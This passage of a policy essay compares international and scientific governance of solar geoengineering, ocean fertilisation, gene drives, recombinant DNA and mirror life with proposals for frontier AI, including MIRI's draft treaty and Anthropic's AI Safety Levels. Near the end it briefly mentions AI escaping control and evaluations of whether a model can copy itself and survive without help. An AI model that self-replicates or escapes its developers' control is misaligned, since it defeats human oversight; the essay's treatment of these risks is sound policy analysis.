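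How well the penalties work depends on which countries apply them. The threat of losing market access persuades a small exporter that needs large customers, but it has far less force against the United States or China, which have the largest markets and the leading developers. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear weapons. They would reserve seats on the governing board for the most advanced AI countries and, if necessary, begin with a small group and expand. They also warn that under the strong version, if a few key markets left, many others could follow. A small group without either of the leading countries would have to ban American or Chinese goods to enforce its standards, and would probably suffer more from the ban than the country it targeted.

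## The case for prohibition

Consent and certification work only if some authority can grant permission fairly and withdraw it in time. Advocates of prohibition think a few technologies have no such authority and are unlikely to get one. They conclude that governments should agree not to use these technologies, and preferably not to develop them. Campaigners have developed this argument most fully for solar geoengineering.

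### Why nobody could approve it fairly

The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement began in January 2022 with an open letter and an article in the journal *WIREs Climate Change*. Its central claim is that planetary deployment "cannot be fairly and effectively governed in the current system of international institutions". Somebody would have to choose how much to cool the Earth and at which latitudes to release reflective particles. Governments would have to keep agreeing on those choices for generations, because stopping abruptly would bring the warming back.

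*Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) supports the claim by examining possible voting rules for such decisions. (Frank Biermann also helped to launch the campaign.) If each country had one vote, developing countries would hold about 130 of roughly 190 votes, and the United States would probably not accept being outvoted on the world's temperature. Rules that favour powerful states, as in the UN Security Council or the International Monetary Fund, would be unacceptable to most other countries. No international body gives extra votes to the countries most vulnerable to harm. Votes could depend on past cuts in emissions, but the Paris Agreement sets no common benchmark for measuring them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has required separate majorities of rich and poor countries for some decisions since 1990, but its lists of rich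 and poor countries date from that period.

Supporters of a ban on solar geoengineering argue that it would require much less of institutions than managing the technology's use. Governments would decide once and would not have to manage the global temperature, so the usual rule of one vote per country would be enough.

The argument is sound about managing a deployment but weaker on how a ban would come about. A ban meant to stop the United States or China would need their agreement, just as a licensing system would, however many states voted for the text. The claim that no acceptable voting rule could be found is also a prediction, and negotiators of the Montreal Protocol invented its double majority when they needed it.

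A government that joined the Non-Use Agreement would make five commitments. It would stop its funding agencies from supporting the development of solar geoengineering, ban outdoor experiments, and refuse to grant patents on the technology. It would not deploy the technology, even if someone else had developed it. It would also oppose treating it as a policy option in international institutions, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The last commitment is the hardest to defend, because it would discourage the main scientific body on the subject from assessing a technology that other states might use anyway.

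Few of these commitments would do much to restrain frontier AI. Withdrawing public money would have little effect because private investors pay for most of the leading models. Denying patents would also do little, since developers protect their methods more through secrecy. Only the ban on experiments has an obvious counterpart in AI, a limit on training new models.

### What earlier bans offer

Gupta and colleagues searched existing international law for elements that could be used in a non-use treaty. They found no complete model, but they drew a lesson from each of many regimes.

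| Earlier regime | Relevant feature | Lesson that Gupta and colleagues take |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines convention (1997) | Campaigners and a few governments began it against American opposition | A ban can start without the great powers and still influence them |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | A general ban with detailed duties and inspections | A ban can extend to research that aims at a forbidden product |
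| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Inspectors monitor civilian nuclear work | Watching the permitted activity protects the ban |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Annexes list the controlled chemicals | Members can widen a ban without reopening the treaty |
| Antarctic environmental protocol (1991) | Forbids mining, with a route to revision after 50 years | A ban can include the conditions for ending it |
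| London Protocol on dumping at sea (1996) | Lists what ships may dump and forbids the rest | A ban can cover substances whose effects nobody knows yet |
| Basel Convention on hazardous waste (1989) | Requires states to regulate private companies | A treaty between states can reach businesses indirectly |
| American rules on human cloning | No federal money for the research | Governments can discourage a technology without outlawing it |

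The landmines convention carries the most political weight in the argument, but its recent history is mixed. The United States never joined, yet it restricted its own use of mines for years. In November 2024, however, it agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The stigma against mines held up better without American membership than it did once there was a war nearby. A treaty can also attract many states but not the ones that matter most. Gupta and colleagues trace the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons from a six-country initiative in 1998 to a 2017 vote in which 122 states were in favour. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

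The precedents for inspection also look better on paper than in practice. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge" inspection of another at short notice. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it, though Gupta and colleagues mistakenly write that it needs a three-quarters majority to proceed. No member has ever used this unusually strong power.

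A more basic difference is how much harm a country can do by staying outside the ban. A country that keeps landmines endangers mainly the places where it lays them, so a ban that covers most countries still prevents most of the injuries. But one state with a fleet of aircraft could change the climate for everybody. A ban on solar geoengineering would therefore have to deter nearly every capable state, as would a ban on an AI system that nobody could control.

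### Decision X/33, clause by clause

The closest thing to an existing ban on geoengineering is paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, which the CBD's parties adopted in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010. The CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces it in full. How strong the paragraph looks depends largely on whether one focuses on 8(w) itself, which says to "ensure" that no such activities take place, or on the opening of paragraph 8, which only "invites" governments "to consider" this guidance.

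Paragraph 8 invites governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below", so they are not obliged to follow it. Subparagraph (w) uses a much firmer verb, asking governments to "ensure" that no geoengineering activities "that may affect biodiversity take place". The words "may affect" mean that a government need not wait for proof of damage, and the text cites the precautionary approach. It also cites Article 14 of the convention, on assessing environmental impacts in advance and consulting other states that might suffer them.

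The restriction applies "in the absence of" control mechanisms that are global, transparent, effective and based on science. It lasts until there is "an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and governments have given "appropriate consideration" to the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks. These are the features of a moratorium, since they describe how the restriction would end. But the parties did not appoint a committee to declare that the conditions had been met. A government could decide for itself that the science was adequate, and there would be no procedure for settling the dispute if its neighbours disagreed.

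Small-scale scientific research is exempt if it takes place "in a controlled setting", complies with Article 3 of the convention, is necessary to gather specific data, and follows a thorough assessment of its possible effects on the environment. Article 3 recognises a state's right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility not to damage the environment beyond its borders. The decision does not define "controlled setting". The phrase could mean a laboratory, which would rule out every balloon flight, or an experiment whose effects the researchers can contain, in which case a small outdoor test could qualify. The reference to Article 3 slightly favours the second reading, because a rule about harm abroad would be almost pointless for work that never left a laboratory.

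A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering to include any technology that deliberately reduces sunlight, or removes carbon from the atmosphere, on a large scale that may affect biodiversity. The definition excludes capturing carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the air. It might include a very large tree-planting programme, which shows how easily a definition written for one technology can cover others.

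The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 18–29 October 2010* (2010) called the meeting's result "a de facto moratorium on geo-engineering". The phrase is fair if the stress falls on *de facto*, because the decision is structured like a moratorium but lacks the legal force of one. The United States, as a non-party, did not take part in adopting it.

The parties repeated the paragraph in 2012. They added that no single approach yet met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability, and that governments did not agree on where to place global control mechanisms. They also asked one another to report what they had done to implement the 2010 text. A later decision, in the UN treaty database InforMEA, records that "very few Parties responded". Most governments had probably done nothing, because nobody in their territory was attempting geoengineering.

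At the sixteenth conference, in Cali, Colombia, in 2024, the parties moved from "invites" to the stronger "urges", though neither word is binding. Decision 16/22 urged them to ensure that the geoengineering restriction and an earlier one on ocean fertilisation were implemented, according to ETC Group's *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024). ETC Group campaigns against geoengineering, so its title presents the outcome as favourably as possible.

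The seventeenth conference met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. A draft on biodiversity and climate change that the CBD circulated for the meeting recalled decision 16/22. The CBD secretariat's closing statement, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports nearly 50 decisions on subjects including synthetic biology and the risk assessment of living modified organisms, but does not mention geoengineering. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes conservation funding as the main dispute. None of these accounts points to a repeal, and a COP decision normally stands until the parties replace it.

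### Rules for the sea and for war

Governments tried to turn a similar restriction into binding law through the London Protocol. In 2008 the parties to the Protocol and to the older London Convention on dumping agreed by consensus, in a non-binding resolution, that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for "legitimate scientific research". Fertilisation means adding iron or other nutrients to make algae bloom, in the hope that the algae will absorb carbon dioxide and sink.

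In 2013 the London Protocol's parties adopted an amendment that would be legally binding. It defines marine geoengineering as deliberate intervention in the marine environment to manipulate natural processes, where the intervention could do harm. Each party would have to forbid placing matter in the sea for any listed activity, unless the list allowed a permit. So far the list contains only ocean fertilisation, and only research can qualify for a permit. A permit requires an assessment of the project's scientific merit, exposure, effects and risks. The amendment is therefore both a prohibition and a licensing system, and the parties can add other techniques to the list later.

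The amendment is carefully drafted but not in force. Two-thirds of the protocol's fifty-odd parties must accept it first, and Gupta and colleagues counted six acceptances by early 2024, more than ten years after its adoption. Some countries have put it into their own law without waiting. The delay matters for AI because the mechanism otherwise looks well suited to it. Negotiators could list forbidden kinds of training or use and extend the list as the technology changed, but if the list took more than a decade to enter into force, it would describe models that developers had long since retired.

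The ENMOD convention of 1977 is in force, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined. It followed the American military's attempts to prolong the rainy season over the Ho Chi Minh Trail by seeding clouds during the Vietnam War. Parties promise not to engage in "military or any other hostile use" of environmental modification that has "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" to harm another party. The ban applies only if the technique counts as environmental modification, the purpose is hostile, the effects meet that threshold, and the victim is also a party.

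Stratospheric aerosol injection would clearly be an environmental modification technique. But a state that cooled the planet to protect its own crops, and caused a drought elsewhere, would have no hostile purpose. The treaty also provides that it shall not hinder peaceful uses. Gupta and colleagues point out that peaceful intent can be hard to establish in advance, and they warn against relying on such open wording for a contested technology. A similar AI treaty would forbid a government from using an AI agent to attack its neighbour's power grid, but would not cover an agent that broke into the grid by mistake, or the training of the model behind it.

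### Four tests of the rules

The ban on ocean fertilisation was first tested within a year. In May 2008, at a conference in Bonn, the CBD's parties had asked governments to prevent the practice except for small studies in coastal waters. ETC Group's *Protect coastal and marine biodiversity from geoengineering* (2024) calls this decision, too, a de facto moratorium. In January 2009 the German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean to run LOHAFEX, a German-Indian experiment with several tonnes of iron. The site was in the open ocean, well outside the coastal waters covered by the exception. Germany's environment ministry, which had presided over the Bonn conference, objected. The research ministry suspended the experiment, commissioned scientific and legal reviews while the ship was at sea, and let the experiment go ahead at the end of the month.

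The rule therefore led to a pause and a review but did not stop the project. The scientists fertilised about 300 square kilometres of ocean and got a bloom, but small crustaceans ate much of it and little carbon sank. That result was bad news for companies hoping to sell carbon credits from ocean fertilisation. It also complicates the case for a strict ban, because a government that applied the CBD text to the letter would have blocked the experiment that produced one of the better arguments against the technology.

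In July 2012 a company backed by the village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific west of the islands, hoping to feed salmon and sell carbon credits. Canada was a party to both the CBD and the London Protocol, and a commercial release of that size fell well outside any research exception. The public learned of it from the press three months later. The London treaties' members expressed grave concern, and Canadian officials searched the company's offices the following year, though apparently no one was ever charged. The rules failed to prevent the release, but they may have made it harder to repeat. No comparable release has come to light since, although the publicity and the lack of buyers for the credits would also explain that.

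Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells "cooling credits" from its balloon flights, launched its first two balloons in the Mexican state of Baja California in 2022. Each carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and the company had not asked Mexico for permission. In January 2023, about three weeks after the launches became public, the Mexican environment ministry announced that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments. It cited the lack of notice and consent, as well as the CBD moratorium, which gave the government a ready justification for acting even though it was non-binding.

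The company then moved its launches to Nevada. American weather modification law requires operators to report their activities but not to get approval. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company, and several states have passed or debated bans, but Mexico's response had still moved the activity across a border without ending it. A few people with balloons can relocate in a month. A large AI company would need longer because it depends on data centres and power supplies, but it would also have far more to gain from moving.

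The cases suggest that soft prohibitions work mainly through governments that already want to act. These rules also influence respectable researchers, who seem to have been the easiest to stop even though they were the least likely to cause a disaster. In 2021, the Swedish Space Corporation called off a flight to test equipment for a Harvard University geoengineering experiment after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The council's letter drew on the CBD decision among other arguments. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any particles.

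### The gene-drive moratorium that governments refused

The CBD has had some success with a prohibition in biotechnology. In 2000 its parties recommended against field tests of "terminator" seeds, which grow into plants whose own seeds are sterile, and IISD records that they reaffirmed this "ban" in 2006. No company has sold such seeds. However, the restriction was again non-binding, and governments were asking companies to give up a technology that had already become a liability. After protests by farmers, the seed company Monsanto had promised in 1999 not to commercialise it.

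Gene drives had stronger defenders. At the CBD conference in Cancún in 2016, more than 160 organisations called for a moratorium on research and release, but the parties declined to adopt one. Campaigners tried again at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2018. Many African governments opposed a moratorium because a drive against the mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* could save lives in their countries, where malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, most of them young children.

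In decision 14/19, the parties settled on asking governments to consider releasing a gene drive, even experimentally, only after a sound case-by-case risk assessment and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, the organisers must also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "in accordance with national circumstances" recur throughout the text. The decision does not require the consent of neighbouring countries, although the mosquitoes would cross into them.

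Decision X/33 holds back geoengineering as a whole until the world is ready for it, whereas decision 14/19 lets gene drive projects go ahead case by case. The difference seems to follow from who expected to benefit. In 2010 no government was defending a geoengineering programme that its people urgently needed, but by 2018 several were defending gene drives. In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which include governments and private groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. National governments can be stricter than the international decision. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's government shut down the work of Target Malaria, the research group that had been preparing for an eventual release of gene drive mosquitoes there, even though the mosquitoes it was then testing carried no gene drive.

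Frontier AI has more defenders than either technology, because hundreds of millions of people use it and governments expect it to bring growth and military advantage. Judging by these precedents, a general moratorium on frontier AI would probably fail, as the proposed moratorium on gene drives did. Its supporters would have a better chance of prohibiting something that few people depend on yet.

### Proposals to ban superintelligence

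The best-known AI proposals aim at something narrower. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such a system safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon signed, and tens of thousands of others followed.

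The argument about fair approval applies rather well here. A country can decide for itself whether its schools should use chatbots, but a decision to build a system that nobody could control would affect everyone, and no voting rule for that decision would satisfy the United States, China and every other country. However, the statement is only a few dozen words long and does not specify a mechanism.

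In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft international agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would keep all but the smallest groups of specialised chips in facilities that inspectors could monitor. They would also outlaw research that might lead to superintelligence by other routes, such as methods for achieving the same capabilities with much less computation. People could keep using existing models.

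Trager and colleagues gave the same figure, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as an example of a threshold above which a developer might need a licence. MIRI would make training above that threshold illegal. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly twenty times that amount of compute to train. The draft would forbid new models on a scale that the industry passed years ago, a much wider ban than the word "superintelligence" suggests. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger begins and because training methods keep improving.

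| Instrument | Trigger | Exceptions | How it ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBD decision X/33 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Small, controlled, assessed research | Adequate science, consideration of risks and global controls; nobody appointed to judge | None |
| London Protocol amendment | Placing matter in the sea for a listed activity | Research with a permit | Parties change the list | National law, once in force |
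| ENMOD | Hostile use with serious effects on another party | Peaceful uses | No provision for lifting the ban | Complaint to the UN Security Council |
| Non-Use Agreement | Developing or deploying solar geoengineering | Indoor and general climate research | None stated | Left to negotiation |
| CBD decision 14/19 | Releasing a gene drive | None needed; the text sets conditions | Each project meets the conditions | None |
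| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | Less capable AI | Scientific consensus and public support; nobody appointed to judge | None |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; certain research | Existing models; smaller monitored runs | When development can proceed safely | Inspection, sanctions and, in the last resort, force |

The superintelligence statement resembles decision X/33. Both forbid an activity until the science is good enough and the wider consequences have received attention, and neither specifies who decides when those conditions are met. The statement is also harder to apply because it prohibits a level of ability. Officials can see an aircraft releasing sulphur dioxide, but they may not learn that a model is superintelligent until somebody has built it. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by regulating computation, which can be measured beforehand,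 but it also covers many models that are nowhere near superintelligent.

### Research, and the people who ignore bans

Scientists who want more research on solar geoengineering object that a ban would keep governments from learning what they need to know. Sarah Doherty, James Hansen and others argued in a 2023 open letter that leaders might one day have to decide whether to deploy the technology, and would make a worse decision if they knew too little about it. The objection is especially strong against a moratorium that ends only when the science is adequate, because a strict enough moratorium would block the research needed to end it.

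Gupta and colleagues reply that prohibitions can be narrow. Chemical companies have kept discovering medicines for decades under the ban on chemical weapons, and a non-use treaty could still allow research on volcanoes and the stratosphere, and even computer simulations of geoengineering. The reply is persuasive for simulations but weaker for small outdoor experiments, which the Non-Use Agreement would ban and which may be the only way to learn how particles behave in the real stratosphere. In 2025 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor tests. Britain is a party to the CBD, so its government evidently believes that such tests fit within the exception in decision X/33.

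The comparison with chemistry is weaker still for AI. A drug company does not need to make nerve gas, but the general ability that might make a model dangerous is also what customers pay for. Safety researchers may need that ability too. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems. Anthropic sells them and so has an interest in making this claim, and researchers still have plenty to learn about existing models. But if the claim is even partly right, a ban that lasts until safety is proven would need an exception for building some of the models it forbids. The London Protocol amendment offers a usable pattern: it requires a permit and a test of scientific merit for each experiment, and it bars commercial use. An AI version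 would also have to require developers to secure the model's weights, because a research model would be as useful as a commercial one if stolen.

The other objection is that bans restrain only those who obey them. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons. Defenders of prohibition can answer that a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every offender. A ban deprives violators of investors, insurers, staff and suppliers, and it gives governments like Mexico's a reason to step in. Unlike the pauses that individual AI companies have announced for themselves, a ban also reassures those who hold back that their rivals are supposed to do the same.

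Whether that answer is enough depends on how much damage a single violator can do. It is nearly enough for someone releasing a few balloons, who does no harm. But if a superintelligent system escaped control, it would not help that every other developer had complied. MIRI accepts this, which is why its draft agreement contemplates sabotage or military force against a country that stays outside and refuses to stop. None of the geoengineering rules goes nearly so far. A threat to bomb data centres would be credible against a small state, but against a nuclear power it could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty exists to prevent. The draft therefore works only if the United States and China both join, and MIRI concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

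## The case for scientific norms and self-regulation

Advocates of self-regulation argue that researchers and companies can act before Washington and Beijing reach an agreement. The people building a new technology usually notice its dangers before officials do. They can postpone a risky experiment the same week and rewrite a bad rule at their next meeting, whereas the London Protocol's amendment on marine geoengineering, after thirteen years, still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect. Advocates therefore want researchers and companies to write the first rules and governments to adopt the ones that work.

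In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American policy analyst Dean Ball applies the argument to AI. He points out that developers adjust their models almost weekly and that an expensive capability may cost a tenth as much in a year. Lawmakers wrote several legal thresholds before developers began to rely on heavy additional training after the main run, so those thresholds did not cover the first "reasoning" models. Even the developers do not fully understand how their models work. Ball therefore thinks governments should settle who makes and revises the rules, and leave most of the content to bodies that can keep up with the technology.

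### Recombinant DNA, from pause to guidelines

The usual precedent for self-regulation is research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the work after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would either give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows researchers complied.

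The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). The roughly 140 attendees had to decide whether to end the pause, and on what terms.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principles that every experimental design should include containment and that the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers then sorted experiments into four levels of containment.

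| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new combination that should not make the organism more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting animal virus DNA into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure below that outside, weakened host organisms |
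| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, hosts that rigorous tests show cannot spread |

Some experiments were too dangerous even for the top level of containment. The statement deferred cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing any culture of more than 10 litres that could make a harmful product.

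The most original idea was biological containment. Geneticists would breed bacteria and viruses that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so any that escaped would probably do no harm. The participants expected this to improve safety by many orders of magnitude, and they promised to share the weakened strains freely. They also insisted that researchers test the strains before relying on them.

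Berg and colleagues were frank about how little they knew. They called the risk levels interim and wanted protection to be strictest at the start, then revised as evidence came in. This is the best feature of the model, because it let the scientists act while admitting they were uncertain.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The NIH had no general power to regulate science, but it funded much of the research and made compliance a condition of its grants. Later revisions extended the rules to all recombinant work at any institution that took NIH money for such research, regardless of who funded the project. Local biosafety committees reviewed experiments, and a national committee advised on the riskiest ones.

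The funding condition gave the scientists' norms some force. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his department. The rules did not bind private companies that took no NIH money, though many said they followed them. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone but passed none.

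Over the following years the NIH relaxed most of the restrictions, as experience suggested the early fears had been excessive. No one has traced an epidemic to a recombinant DNA experiment of that period. That can't all be credited to the rules, because much of the work may never have been very dangerous. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop, design precautions and start again, but it is weaker evidence that their precautions would be enough for a catastrophically dangerous technology.

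### What Asilomar left out

The 1974 letter had asked for a meeting of "involved scientists", so most of those invited were scientists. A few lawyers and a group of journalists also came, but no one represented the public, environmental groups or the technicians who would handle the cultures. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, calls the participants an elite group. Most of those who voted on the restrictions had a professional interest in lifting them.

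The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes, and in their statement they mentioned industry, medicine and agriculture mainly as areas where serious problems might arise later. This was partly sensible, since in four days biologists could agree on specifications for a safety cabinet but not on the ethics of changing human heredity. The omissions still mattered, because Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and laboratory safety rules could not have constrained it.

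The public soon demanded a say. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearings, the panel recommended allowing the work under somewhat stricter conditions than the NIH required. The council made those conditions a local law that also bound private companies. The episode weakens the claim that only specialists can judge such questions, because the residents relied on specialists for the facts but reached a workable decision of their own.

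### He Jiankui and mirror life

Asilomar had set aside the alteration of human heredity. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene *CCR5* so that the girls would resist HIV. Scientists had already agreed on a norm against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The organisers of a 2015 international summit had declared that doing so would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. China's 2003 guidelines also forbade it but carried hardly any penalties.

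The norm against implanting edited embryos failed before the birth. He Jiankui treated a 2017 report by the American science academies, which described strict conditions under which such editing might one day be acceptable, as support for going ahead. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans but did not raise a public alarm, perhaps because no one had told them where to report their concerns. The norm worked better afterwards. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, which would have been unlikely without an agreed standard, and his university dismissed him. But the lasting deterrent came from the state. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Berg himself joined a call in 2019 for governments to commit publicly to a moratorium on pregnancies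 from edited embryos.

A second test, over mirror life, has gone better so far. All known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of these molecules. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise other organisms largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought building one was at least a decade away, and recommended that researchers not try and that funders not support attempts.

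Some of the authors had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the goal. In February 2025, many participants at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary endorsed a statement against creating mirror life, and conferences in Paris and Manchester discussed the details later that year. The hardest detail to settle was where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble such proteins cheaply, would also be a large step towards a mirror cell, and researchers disagreed about whether to forbid making mirror ribosomes.

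Mirror life is close to an ideal case for self-regulation. The danger is many years away, few laboratories have the skills to create it, most of them depend on public or charitable grants, and no company earns money from a mirror bacterium. He Jiankui's case lacked some of these advantages, since any well-equipped fertility clinic could attempt what he did. Frontier AI shares only one of them, the small number of developers.

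### The Oxford Principles and SCoPEx

Solar geoengineering researchers tried to write their norms before they had anything to test. In 2009 Steve Rayner and four other British academics sent a parliamentary committee the Oxford Principles, which have five parts:

- governments should regulate geoengineering as a public good
- the public should take part in decisions about it
- researchers should disclose their plans and publish their results
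- independent experts should assess the effects
- rules should be in place before anyone deploys the technology

The principles contain little detail on how to do any of this. In 2012 a British team cancelled a plan to spray water from a balloon a kilometre up, partly because two people linked to the project had applied for a patent on similar equipment. The first principle does not forbid patents outright, so it could add to the dispute over that patent application but not settle it.

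The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) at Harvard went further in submitting to scrutiny. Its scientists first proposed it in 2014. A propelled balloon would climb to about 20 kilometres, release up to a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and changed the chemistry of the air. The aim was to improve computer models, not to produce cooling. A typical airliner releases more material in one flight than the experiment would have, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025).

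In 2019 Harvard set up an independent advisory committee to review the project's legality, safety, scientific merit, transparency and dealings with the public. Shuchi Talati, who founded a non-profit that promotes fair decision-making on geoengineering, was a member. She praises its range of expertise but thinks it started late, five years after the proposal.

When the Saami Council objected to the equipment test in Sweden in 2021, it cited the CBD decision, but it also complained that nobody had consulted the Sami people and that the advisory committee appointed by Harvard consisted almost entirely of Americans. It opposed the technology itself as well. The committee could assure the Swedes that the balloon was safe, but a body appointed by Harvard could hardly settle the council's question of who had the right to start pursuing the technology. The committee recommended against flying until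 the team had engaged with people in Sweden. The researchers considered an American site before Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

Talati contrasts SCoPEx with a University of Washington project in Alameda, California. Its organisers checked that spraying sea salt from an old aircraft carrier was legal, began, and explained the project to residents only after the press had announced it. The city council stopped the work in 2024, although independent studies found no danger to health or the environment. Both projects failed, so openness did not get SCoPEx permission, and some scientists have concluded that they should say less in future.

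At the end of 2025, oversight in the field was uneven. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had placed its 22 geoengineering projects, five of them with outdoor experiments, under an independent committee on which Talati also sits. The committee oversees only projects the agency funds, the same limit the NIH faced. Stardust Solutions, a start-up that had raised $60 million to develop and patent a reflective particle, had no outside oversight and no peer-reviewed publications.

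Talati wants a coordinated system that gives researchers clear instructions, enforces standards and changes with the science. Funders, universities and civil society groups would share the work, because she finds no international body able or willing to do it. Researchers would also have to specify whom they will consult at each stage and what those people can change, from the choice of research questions to the site of a test. This is a better plan than another set of principles, but it leaves open who would enforce the standards against a company that takes no grants and publishes nothing.

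### AI Safety Levels

AI companies have borrowed from the biologists. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published a Responsible Scaling Policy built on "AI safety levels" (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms, which, like Asilomar's, run from one to four. The policy required Anthropic to protect a model better against theft, escape and misuse by customers as the model's abilities grew.

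The policy placed a chess program at level 1. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities that were too unreliable to matter much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without help. A model would also reach level 3 if extra training, at less than 1% of the original training cost, would make it meet either condition. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

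| | American biosafety levels | Anthropic's AI Safety Levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Known properties of an organism and the planned work with it | Abilities that the developer's tests find in a model |
| Top level with defined precautions | Level 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus | Level 3; Anthropic left the rest for later |
| Who chooses the level | The researcher, usually subject to a local committee | Anthropic |
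| Who checks | The committee, funders and, for the most dangerous agents, federal inspectors | Anthropic's staff and board |
| Cost of a breach | Loss of grants; for some agents, prosecution | Loss of reputation |

The triggers differ because a laboratory that orders a sample of Ebola virus knows its properties before it arrives, whereas a developer has to train a model, at least partly, to find out what it can do. Anthropic acknowledged that the higher levels described systems nobody had built yet, and compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it". AI also has no equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because stolen weights will work as well on the thief's computers as on the owner's.

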